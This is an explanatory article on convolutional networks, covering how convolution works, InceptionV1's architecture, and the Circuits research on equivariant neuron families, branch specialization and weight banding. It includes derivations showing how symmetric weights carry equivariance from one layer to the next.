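# Naturally occurring equivariance, branch specialization and weight banding in convolutional networks

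## Convolutional networks and the three regularities

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that recognises what an image contains. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network labels a large set of photographs well. The usual set is ImageNet, whose competition version has roughly 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

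Engineers choose a convolutional network's layers and their sizes, and training sets the weights. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI described three regularities in the trained weights. Many neurons are rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of one another. Where a layer divides into parallel branches, neurons of one kind tend to be in the same branch. The weights of the last convolutional layer often form horizontal stripes. All three regularities are relevant to how far a network's architecture and training images determine which mechanisms it learns.

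### What a convolutional layer computes

A kernel is a small grid of weights. The layer places it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the kernel one step and does the same again. Here a 3×3 kernel slides over an image of five rows and six columns, dark (0) on the left and light (1) on the right:

```
image              kernel         result
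0 0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
```

At the far left the kernel covers only zeros, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, its last column lies on three ones and the sum is 3. At the far right both outer columns lie on ones and cancel, so the sum is 0 again. The grid of results is a feature map, and this one marks where dark turns to light.

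Now move the edge one pixel to the right, so that each row of the image reads 0 0 0 0 1 1. Each row of the map becomes 0 0 3 3: the map has shifted by one step as well. This happens because the layer uses the same nine weights everywhere, so a given patch of pixels produces the same sum wherever it lies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express this sharing of weights as an equation. Let $w_{ab}(p, q)$ be the weight that connects channel *a* at position *p* to channel *b* of the next layer at position *q*. Then, for every shift *t*,

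$$w_{ab}(p,\,q) = w_{ab}(p+t,\,q+t)$$

Mathematicians call such a fixed, predictable response to a change in the input equivariance. Convolution guarantees it only for shifts. If the example image is turned by 90 degrees, so that the edge runs horizontally, the kernel returns 0 everywhere. To detect horizontal edges, the layer needs a second kernel, which is the first one turned by 90 degrees. The design doesn't supply either kernel, so a trained network that has both must have learned both.

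Real layers work on several grids at once, called channels. A colour image, for example, has a red, a green and a blue channel. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains that the layer applies a separate kernel to each input channel and adds the results position by position to make one output map. Most networks then add a constant to the map and set every negative value to zero, which is called rectification. The resulting map is one input channel for the next layer. Interpretability researchers usually call a channel a neuron, because the same small filter produces every value in it.

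### Padding, stride and pooling

The example turned a 5×6 image into a 3×4 map. Over many layers this shrinkage adds up: the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that ten layers of 5×5 kernels cut a 240×240 image down to 200×200, which removes 30% of it, all at the borders. Padding prevents this by surrounding the input with a frame of zeros. Stride is the distance the kernel moves between one sum and the next. For an input of width *i*, a kernel of width *k*, *p* zeros on each side and stride *s*, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

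$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i+2p-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

A 3×3 kernel with stride 1 and one column of zero padding on each side of the input therefore leaves the width unchanged. With stride 2, input widths of 5 and 6 both give an output width of 3, and for width 6 the kernel never covers the last column of padding.

Zero padding and a stride greater than 1 both break the exact match between a shifted image and a shifted map. If the example image is padded with zeros, a kernel with the signs reversed gives 3 along most of the right-hand border, as it would at a real edge from light to dark. With stride 2 and no padding, the original image and the shifted one both produce rows of 0 3, so the map does not show the one-pixel shift. Only shifts by a multiple of the stride move the map by whole steps.

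Pooling also slides a window over a map, but it has no weights. It outputs the largest value in the window (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling), usually with a stride that makes the map smaller. Dumoulin and Visin note that pooling makes the output insensitive to small translations.

At the end of the network, the maps have to be turned into a classification. The older method is a fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every value at every position. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces each map with its mean and classifies from the list of means. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network's error rate was 11.59% with a fully connected layer, 10.88% with dropout (randomly silencing values during training) added before that layer, and 10.41% with global average pooling.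 Averaging discards position, so a single high value in the top left corner of a map gives the same mean as the same value at the bottom right. Lin and colleagues considered this an advantage because it made the network more robust to shifts of the object. The loss of position also matters for the stripes in the last layer.

### InceptionV1 and its relatives

Most of the observations come from one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition. A 224×224 image first passes through ordinary convolutional layers, which interpretability researchers call conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, and through pooling layers that reduce the grid to 28×28. Nine blocks follow, named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block has four branches, which work side by side on the same input:

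- a 1×1 convolution, which combines channels at a single position;
- a 3×3 convolution;
- a 5×5 convolution;
- max pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution.

The block then stacks the outputs of all four branches into one set of channels, and every branch of the next block receives the whole set. The branches are therefore separate only within a block. The table lists how many neurons each branch contributes.

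| Block | Grid | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
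| mixed5a | 7×7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

Convolutions with large kernels need many weights, so a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before the 3×3 and 5×5 ones. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, it reduces 192 incoming channels to 16, from which the 5×5 convolution makes 32. This takes about 16,000 weights, whereas a direct 5×5 convolution would take about 154,000. All input to the 5×5 convolution therefore passes through 16 channels. Szegedy and colleagues justified the branches by efficiency and by the intuition that a network should process an image at several scales. They write that they chose the kernel sizes more for convenience than from necessity. Their design does not assign any subject matter, such as colour or curves, to any branch.

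The layers up to mixed3b count as early, the mixed4 blocks as middle and the mixed5 blocks as late. After mixed5b, global average pooling replaces each of the 1,024 7×7 maps with its mean, and a final layer of about a million weights turns these means into scores for the 1,000 categories. Without the pooling, that layer would need 49 times as many weights.

Three other networks recur in the literature. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and its designers split it across two graphics processors because one had too little memory. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes VGG as a stack of blocks of 3×3 convolutions, with max pooling after each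 block and three fully connected layers at the end. ResNet adds each block's input to its output, so information can also bypass the block.

### How researchers find out what a neuron detects

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that doesn't resemble a photograph. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, which suppresses patterns that activate the neuron only in one exact alignment.

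The simpler method is to search the dataset for photographs that activate the neuron strongly. Photographs show what the neuron responds to in practice, but they cannot separate what causes the response from what merely tends to appear beside it. An optimised image can, because optimisation adds only what raises the activation. However, it may show only one facet of what the neuron responds to. For unit 143 of mixed4a, the optimised image contains eyes and downward curves and suggests the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several dissimilar images, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, though a photograph of a spoon also activated it.

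The weights are a third source of evidence. If researchers know what the neurons in one layer respond to, they can see how a neuron in the next layer is built from them by looking at the connecting kernels. For instance, one neuron in mixed4c has weights that favour car windows at the top of its kernel and wheels at the bottom. In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, the thinning step lies between the two layers, so researchers usually approximate the connecting weights by multiplying the thinning step's weights by those of the convolution that follows and ignoring the rectification between them.

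In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined these methods with others to argue that certain neurons in mixed3b detect curves. They showed the neurons artificial curves and rotated photographs, checked which later neurons use the supposed curve detectors, and rebuilt the detectors by setting weights by hand. They concede that some rare second stimulus could also activate the same neurons.

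### Features and circuits

A feature is the property of an image that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to, such as an edge, a curve or a floppy ear. Features grow more complex with depth. The opening figure of *Feature Visualization* (reproduced by Koop, 2021, in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*) shows edges in conv2d0, textures in mixed3a, patterns in mixed4a, and parts and whole objects by mixed4e. A circuit is a group of features in successive layers together with the weights that connect them. For example, the car neuron forms a small circuit with the window and wheel detectors that feed it.

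Features and neurons do not always match one to one. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Mixed4c has a neuron dedicated to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network hold more features than it has neurons, with little loss as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Counting neurons of a certain kind may therefore miss features that no single neuron carries. Gorton (2024) looked for such features in the early layers of InceptionV1 with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

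### Three patterns larger than a circuit

The three regularities come from the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with expert commentary that the online journal Distill published from 2020 to 2021.

In *naturally occurring equivariance*, many neurons form groups that detect transformed copies of the same pattern. InceptionV1 has a family of ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation, so rotating the image has roughly the same effect as reordering the neurons. The weights between such families have a matching symmetry.

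Branch specialization is the tendency of features of one type to cluster in one branch of a branched layer. In a layer without branches, a feature is equally likely to appear at any position. In InceptionV1, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a concentrates on colour, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b concentrates on curves and shapes built from them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports further examples from mixed4a to mixed4e.

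Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of a network's last convolutional layer. The weights within each row of a kernel are similar, but they differ from row to row. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the pattern in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. They suspect that it preserves information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy.

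Petrov and colleagues call all three "structural phenomena", meaning patterns in features and circuits that are larger than a single circuit. The label fits banding most clearly, because the stripes cover an entire layer. Equivariance is a borderline case. Olah and colleagues describe it both as a motif, which is a small arrangement that recurs in many circuits, and as a structural phenomenon, because a given type of equivariance is common in some layers and rare in others.

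Researchers looked for larger patterns because tracing circuits covers only a small part of a network at a time. A circuit often has fewer than a dozen features, while mixed5b alone has 1,024 neurons. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compare the earlier articles of the thread to an anatomy that studies only tiny veins, and ask whether a network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system. Researchers also wanted to save work. If ten neurons are rotated copies of one another, a researcher who understands one knows most of what there is to know about the other nine.

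## Families of neurons that detect transformed copies of one feature

The 3×3 kernel in the earlier example responds to vertical edges with the light side on the right. Suppose a layer contains this kernel and three copies of it, turned clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. At a position on the edge in the example image, the four neurons have the values (3, 0, 0, 0) after rectification. Turning the image clockwise by 90 degrees puts the dark half at the top and changes the values to (0, 3, 0, 0). Another quarter turn gives (0, 0, 3, 0), so each turn changes only the order of the values.

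A feature family is a set of neurons or features that detect transformed copies of one pattern, as these four do. In December 2020, Olah and colleagues catalogued the families they had found in InceptionV1. They reported finding some families in every network they had studied that was trained on natural images.

### Equivariance and groups

A function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if, for every image $x$,

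$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations that the network computes from the image. The left side is the list it computes from the transformed image, and the right side is the list it computes from the original image, transformed afterwards. The two must be equal.

The symbol $g$ stands for two operations, one on pixels and one on activations. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write them separately:

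$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\,\Phi(x)$$

The two operations look alike for translation, since both are shifts, but they differ for the four edge neurons, where $T_g$ rotates the picture and $T'_g$ moves each number one place along the list.

Definitions of equivariance usually refer to a whole group of transformations. A set of transformations is a group if performing any two in succession is equivalent to performing one member of the set, and if the set also contains the inverse of every member. Shifts by whole pixels form a group, as do turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Turns by 0, 90 and 180 degrees do not, because 90 followed by 180 makes 270. Cohen and Welling also require $T(gh) = T(g)T(h)$, which means that two successive turns must have the same effect as the single combined turn.

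InceptionV1's ten curve detectors fit this definition at least approximately. At a single position in the image, let

$$f(x) = (\mathrm{curve}_1(x), \ldots, \mathrm{curve}_{10}(x))$$

The group consists of the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. Rotating the image by 36 degrees about a point moves each curve detector's value at that point to the next detector. Elsewhere, the value also moves to a new place on the map, because the curve has moved.

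Cohen and Welling derive this behaviour from the formula for convolution. Applying a kernel to a rotated image gives the same map as applying the kernel, rotated back, to the original image and then rotating the result. One neuron's map is therefore not equivariant to rotation, but a stack of maps is if it includes all the rotated copies. This is exact for quarter turns, which map a square pixel grid onto itself. A 36-degree rotation requires interpolating between pixels, so even ten perfect curve detectors would be only approximately equivariant.

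### Invariance, and equivariance without copied neurons

A representation is invariant to a transformation if the transformation leaves it unchanged, so that $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$. This is the special case of equivariance in which $T'_g$ does nothing. Invariance discards information. Invariance to rotation, for example, would lose the direction a curve faces, which the ten curve detectors jointly record. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes an invariant neuron in VGG-19. It responds to a dark grid of the right scale and colour on a brighter background, whatever the position and orientation of the grid lines, so rotated copies of it would be redundant.

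Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful than invariance inside a deep network, because later layers cannot determine whether invariant features are in the right spatial arrangement. A neuron that detects an S-shape, for example, needs inputs that indicate which way each half curves. The same neurons can also be invariant to one change and equivariant to another. The ten curve detectors are together equivariant to rotation, and each is largely invariant to colour and brightness.

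Copied neurons are only one way to satisfy the definition. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, call a representation $\phi$ equivariant to $g$ if a single map $M_g$ predicts the effect of the transformation on every image:

$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x)$$

They add that $M_g$ should be simple, for instance linear. Without this condition the definition would exclude very little, because whenever the image can be reconstructed from its representation, there is some $M_g$ that reconstructs the image, transforms it and computes the representation again.

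Reordering neurons is a particularly simple linear map, but other linear maps work too. Take ten ideal curve detectors $c(x)$, and let the matrix $P_g$ reorder them when the image turns. Now replace them with ten mixtures $Ac(x)$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. Then

$$A\,c(gx) = A P_g\,c(x) = (A P_g A^{-1})\,A\,c(x)$$

The mixtures are also equivariant, with $M_g = A P_g A^{-1}$. In general, though, no mixture is a rotated copy of another, so a researcher who inspected the neurons one at a time would not find a family.

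A neuron can also be equivariant on its own. If a first-layer kernel is its own mirror image, flipping the image flips the neuron's map. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, measured this equivariance in AlexNet by correlating the maps for a flipped image with the flipped maps for the original. In the trained network, equivariance to left-right flips increased from one convolutional layer to the next. It was weaker for up-down flips and weakest for quarter turns. However, their measure compares each neuron only with itself. A low score is therefore not evidence against feature families, because a pair of neurons that detect left-facing and right-facing heads would lower the score even if the two were perfect mirror images of each other.

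### Rotated and rescaled copies

Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges of one orientation. According to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), line detectors make up about a quarter of conv2d2, which also has tiny curve and corner detectors. Mixed3a contains fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other, such as where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background. Mixed3b has rotated families of detectors for object boundaries and for fur that parts in a particular direction. Curve detectors appear in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a.

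Some patterns look the same after less than a full turn. A line turned by 180 degrees is the same line, so a family of line detectors covers every orientation within half a turn. A hatch texture, made of crossing lines, repeats after 90 degrees. If the members of each family were 45 degrees apart, a complete set would have eight curve detectors, four line detectors and two hatch detectors. Each line detector is invariant to half turns, and the family is equivariant to smaller turns.

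Some edge detectors respond only when a particular side of the edge is light, so a half turn changes what they detect. For example, a half turn reverses the signs of the kernel in the earlier example, which then detects edges with the light side on the left. In conv2d1, neurons known as complex Gabors combine filters with opposite signs. They respond to an edge whichever side is light, so rotating one by 180 degrees gives the same detector.

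Copies of different sizes usually belong to different layers. InceptionV1 has one very small circle detector in conv2d2, small ones in mixed3a and large ones by mixed4a. High-low frequency detectors also appear again at a larger scale in mixed4a. Larger copies come later because each convolution or pooling step widens the area of the image that can influence a neuron.

Scale fits the definition less well than rotation does. Enlarging a circle moves the response from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in a later one, so $f(x)$ has to include the activations of several layers. The family also has a smallest and a largest detector, whereas rotation eventually returns to its starting point. If a circle that activates the largest detector is enlarged, there is no next neuron for the response to move to. Lenc and Vedaldi point out a similar limit in images, since repeated shrinking eventually reduces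 any picture to a single pixel.

### Hue, and hue combined with rotation

Hue is a position on the colour wheel, measured in degrees, so changes of hue form a group just as rotations do. Opposite hues, such as blue and yellow, are 180 degrees apart. InceptionV1 has a family of colour centre-surround detectors, each responding to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it. Olah and colleagues found such families up to the seventh or even the eighth layer, which is mixed4b or mixed4c if each block counts as one layer. Rotating a centre-surround pattern does not change it, so a family that covers eight hues has eight detectors.

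Colour-contrast detectors, which are very common in early layers, respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. They vary in both hue and orientation, and the two changes overlap. The table follows a detector that starts with blue on the left:

| Change to the detector | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blue | Yellow |
| Hue raised by 180° | Yellow | Blue |
| Orientation turned by 180° | Yellow | Blue |
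| Both | Blue | Yellow |

To count the detectors, label each one by a hue $h$ and the direction $\theta$ of the side where that hue lies. The opposite side then has hue $h + 180°$ and direction $\theta + 180°$, and it would serve equally well for the label. So $(h, \theta)$ and $(h + 180°, \theta + 180°)$ are two names for one detector, which is equivalent to the rule that Olah and colleagues give:

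$$(h + 180°,\ \theta) = (h,\ \theta + 180°)$$

Eight hues and eight orientations give 64 labels, but each detector has two of them, so there are 32 distinct detectors. Olah and colleagues draw the family as a grid in which orientation runs through 360 degrees but hue only through 180, which with these numbers gives four rows of eight. Moving past the last row returns to the first, with every orientation shifted by 180 degrees.

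The overlap exists only because the two hues are opposites. From mixed3a onwards, many colour detectors instead compare a colour with the absence of colour. If blue is on the left and grey on the right, changing blue to its opposite hue gives yellow and grey, whereas rotating the detector by 180 degrees gives grey and blue. In such a family, eight hues and eight orientations would make 64 distinct detectors.

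### Reflected copies

In the middle layers, rotated families become less prominent and pairs of left-right mirror images become common. The examples in Olah and colleagues' catalogue are detectors for dog snouts that point left or right, for S-curves and their mirror images, and for a human to the left or right of an animal. The symmetry group has only two members, the flip and no change, because flipping twice restores the image.

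The mirror image of a plain arc is the same arc at another orientation, so a complete family of rotated curve detectors already includes it. However, no rotation in the plane turns an S-curve into its mirror image. Rotating a left-facing dog's head by a half turn makes the snout point right, but it also turns the head upside down.

An edge can occur at any angle, so all the rotated copies of an edge detector are useful, but most rotated copies of a whole-face detector would rarely respond to anything. Farzmahdi and colleagues observe that flipping a photograph from left to right usually gives an equally natural picture of the same content, while an up-down flip or a quarter turn does not. Photographs seldom show upside-down dogs, for example. Romero and Hoogendoorn (2019), in *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks*, make a related point about the parts of an object, noting that an upright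 face never has a horizontal nose.

### Testing a family by rotating its stimuli

Neurons whose optimised images look like rotated copies of one another may still behave differently. To check, researchers take images that excite one neuron, rotate them in small steps and record how every neuron in the supposed family responds. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports this test for the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each neuron's response formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose.

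The same recording distinguishes the cases described above. As the stimulus rotates through a full turn, a curve detector's response should peak once, a line detector's twice and a hatch detector's four times. A rotation-invariant neuron's response should stay constant. To test for colour or reflection, the experimenter changes the image's hue or flips it instead of rotating it.

Photographs contain much besides curves, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii but were selective for orientation. They responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tight, because a tight curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. The researchers also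 tried angles to test whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation. The angles excited the neurons, but the response grew as the corners became rounder.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports a similar experiment on the family in mixed3a. Each artificial image had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The images varied in orientation and in the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

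These experiments are good evidence that the neurons share a preference that differs only in orientation, but weaker evidence that they detect nothing else, because the experimenters chose stimuli already known to excite one of them. Cammarata and colleagues tested for other functions in a single curve detector, unit 379 of mixed3b. One of them hand-sorted more than 800 images sampled from all levels of activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation, with each level weighted by its strength and frequency. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they found faint curves in many of the images the labeller had marked as unrelated. This makes a common second function unlikely for this neuron, but they did not check the other nine in the same way.

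The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature altered the neurons' activation by several standard deviations. So two members of the family may respond quite differently to an image and its rotated copy, even though their bumps look alike.

Finally, the test compares only the neurons' behaviour, and two neurons could behave alike but compute their responses differently. Checking for this difference requires comparing their weights.

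### Missing members and missing groups

Real curve detectors are not evenly spaced at 36 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations that the mixed3b family covers. Double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve features in several of them. When a curve rotates into a gap, no neuron takes on the value its neighbour had, so $f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$ fails for that rotation. The rotations still form a group and act on images. Only the set of neurons is incomplete, and the definition can be used to predict what a missing neuron would detect.

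Olah and colleagues also list families in which the transformation itself is less regular. Some dog-head detectors come in versions for short and long snouts, and some features have human and dog versions. A network trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, has neurons that differ in camera perspective. The table compares these families with the more regular ones.

| Family | Transformations | Do they form a group that acts on images? |
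|---|---|---|
| Curves, lines, hatch textures | Rotation | Yes, exactly for quarter turns and approximately for others |
| Colour centre-surround | Change of hue | Yes |
| Left and right snouts | Reflection | Yes |
| Small and large circles | Change of size | Only in principle, since real images and families have a smallest and a largest size |
| Camera perspective | Movement of the camera | They form a group, but it acts on the scene |
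| Short and long snouts, human and dog | Replacement of one object or part by another | No |

Camera movements can be combined and undone, like the elements of a mathematical group. But a single photograph does not contain enough information to work out how the scene looks from another position, because the new view depends on how far away objects are and may reveal surfaces that were hidden. An experimenter could run the test with photographs of one scene from several positions, or with a computer-generated scene.

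No well-defined operation on images changes snout length or species. No operation on pixels turns every human into a dog and every dog back into the same human, and it is unclear what "lengthen the snout" should do to a photograph of a car. The neurons' side of the equivariance equation poses no difficulty, because two neurons can always be swapped on paper and swapping them twice restores the order. But the equation also contains $f(g\cdot x)$, which has no meaning without an operation $g$ on images.

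Olah and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are not equivariance in the classical sense, but they think the phenomenon is essentially the same. In each case, the neurons follow a template with one part replaced. This is a weaker claim than equivariance, but the weights can still provide evidence for it. If the human and dog versions of a neuron have the same pattern of incoming weights, except that human detectors replace dog detectors, then the similarity is part of the network's mechanism. Otherwise, the neurons may only seem alike to people.

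### Families as human judgements

Researchers found these families by inspecting neurons one by one. *An Overview of Early Vision* sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into "ad-hoc, human defined" families. The researchers suspect that some of these families are real, but they describe many others as categories of convenience or say they have little confidence in them. They studied a few neurons in great detail and spent only a few minutes on many others. A number of neurons in mixed3b fit no simple description. Olah and colleagues' statement that the vast majority of early features seem equivariant to rotation, hue or scale depends on this sorting, so it is best read as an informed impression.

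Whether a neuron belongs to a family can be debatable even after close study. Unit 406 of mixed4a looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues therefore prefer to describe it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, and they cite it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

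Even within a well-established family, the symmetry is only approximate. The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and those in mixed3b do not. Olah and colleagues warn that a researcher who studies one neuron and assumes the rest match would miss any small exceptions or slight differences in connections that other members of the family may have.

Some families recur in other networks, which makes it less likely that they are accidents of InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Their preferred orientations vary somewhat between networks, but in each the family covers the full 360 degrees.

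## Circuits whose weights transform with the features

Rotated stimuli can't show whether the members of a family compute their responses in the same way, so researchers also compare the weights. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that the weights between feature families often have a symmetry that matches that of the neurons, and they consider the weight symmetry deeper.

### The relation between the weights

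Let $T$ be the operation that replaces every neuron by its transformed counterpart. For a clockwise quarter turn, $T$ replaces a detector for curves that bulge upward by the detector for curves that bulge to the right. The weights are symmetric if, for every neuron $a$ in one layer and every neuron $b$ in the next,

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

The weight then depends only on how the two neurons are related. If an early detector for upward curves excites a later detector for upward curves, the early detector for rightward curves must excite the later detector for rightward curves by the same amount. The equation does not determine the size or sign of the weight.

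In ordinary convolution, $T$ is a shift. If we treat each position on a feature map as a separate feature, $a$ stands for channel *a* at position *p* and $b$ for channel *b* at position *q*. A shift by *t* keeps the channels and moves the positions to *p + t* and *q + t*, so the relation becomes the weight-sharing equation, $w_{ab}(p,\,q) = w_{ab}(p+t,\,q+t)$. The architecture enforces the relation only for shifts, so InceptionV1 must have learned any other symmetry of its weights, and such symmetries hold only approximately.

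A rotation changes the channel and also moves the position, so the kernel has to rotate too. Let $K_{a \to b}(u)$ be the weight at offset $u$ from the centre of the kernel that connects $a$ to $b$, and let $gu$ be the same offset after the rotation. The relation becomes

$$K_{T(a) \to T(b)}(gu) = K_{a \to b}(u)$$

In words, the kernel between the two rotated neurons is the original kernel, rotated. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019), which deals with networks whose designers impose such symmetries, gives a broader version:

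$$k(gx) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,k(x)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g^{-1})$$

Here $k(x)$ is the matrix of all the weights at offset $x$, and the matrices $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ describe how the input and output channels change. If $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ only reorder the channels, the formula reduces to the relation above.

### Why symmetric weights make the next layer equivariant

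Suppose that the earlier layer is already equivariant. Rotating the image then moves the value of neuron $a$ at position $p$ to neuron $T(a)$ at position $gp$. With $x$ for the original activations and $x'$ for those of the rotated image,

$$x'_{T(a)}(gp) = x_a(p)$$

Before rectification, the next layer computes for each neuron $b$ and position $q$

$$y_b(q) = \sum_a \sum_u K_{a \to b}(u)\, x_a(q+u)$$

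Now take the rotated image and look at neuron $T(b)$ at position $gq$. Its value is a sum over all input neurons and all offsets. Every input neuron is $T(a)$ for exactly one $a$, and for quarter turns every offset is $gu$ for exactly one $u$, so the sum has the form

$$y'_{T(b)}(gq) = \sum_a \sum_u K_{T(a) \to T(b)}(gu)\, x'_{T(a)}(gq+gu)$$

Both factors simplify. By the weight relation, the kernel value equals $K_{a \to b}(u)$. Since $gq + gu = g(q+u)$, the equivariance of the earlier layer makes the activation equal to $x_a(q+u)$. What remains is the formula for $y_b(q)$, so

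$$y'_{T(b)}(gq) = y_b(q)$$

The rotation therefore moves each value in the later layer to the next neuron in the family and to the rotated position, as it did in the earlier layer.

The layer then adds a constant to each map and rectifies the result. Adding the constants preserves the symmetry if $b$ and $T(b)$ have the same constant, a condition that *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (Ravanbakhsh, 2020) states alongside the condition on the weights. Rectification acts on each value separately, so rectifying before a reordering gives the same result as rectifying after it. The same argument applies to the next layer, and the symmetry continues through the network until a layer whose weights lack it.

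Whether equivariant behaviour also implies symmetric weights is a separate matter. For a layer without rectification it does. Ravanbakhsh writes $A_g$ and $B_g$ for the matrices that reorder the input and output neurons. Equivariance means that $B_g W x = W A_g x$ for every possible input $x$. Two matrices that agree on every input are equal, so

$$B_g W A_g^{\top} = W$$

and this is the weight relation, written for all pairs of neurons at once. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, prove the equivalence for layers that end in a strictly monotonic function, one that never gives the same output for two different inputs.

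Rectification isn't strictly monotonic, because it turns every negative number into zero. Suppose two neurons have only negative weights, no constant, and inputs that are never negative. Both neurons always output zero, so they behave identically however much their weights differ. The proof also needs the equation to hold for every combination of activations, but the earlier layer of a real network produces only some of them. Symmetric weights therefore provide evidence that the rotation tests can't. For whole networks, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that an equivariant network can compute the same function with equivariant layers, if its parameters meet a condition called identifiability.

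If a neuron is invariant, $T$ leaves it where it is, so $T(a) = a$. Olah and colleagues sort circuits by whether this holds for the inputs, the outputs or neither:

| Circuit | Relation | Visible pattern in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | $K_{a \to T(b)}(gu) = K_{a \to b}(u)$ | All copies share their inputs, and the kernels rotate from one output to the next |
| Equivariant to invariant | $K_{T(a) \to b}(gu) = K_{a \to b}(u)$ | One output combines all copies, and the kernels rotate from one input to the next |
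| Equivariant to equivariant | $K_{T(a) \to T(b)}(gu) = K_{a \to b}(u)$ | The inputs change places and the kernels rotate |

In the networks that Cohen and Welling designed, the first layer similarly differs from the later ones. It takes an image, which has positions but no orientation channels, and returns maps that have both. Every later layer takes and returns maps of this kind.

### From invariant to equivariant features

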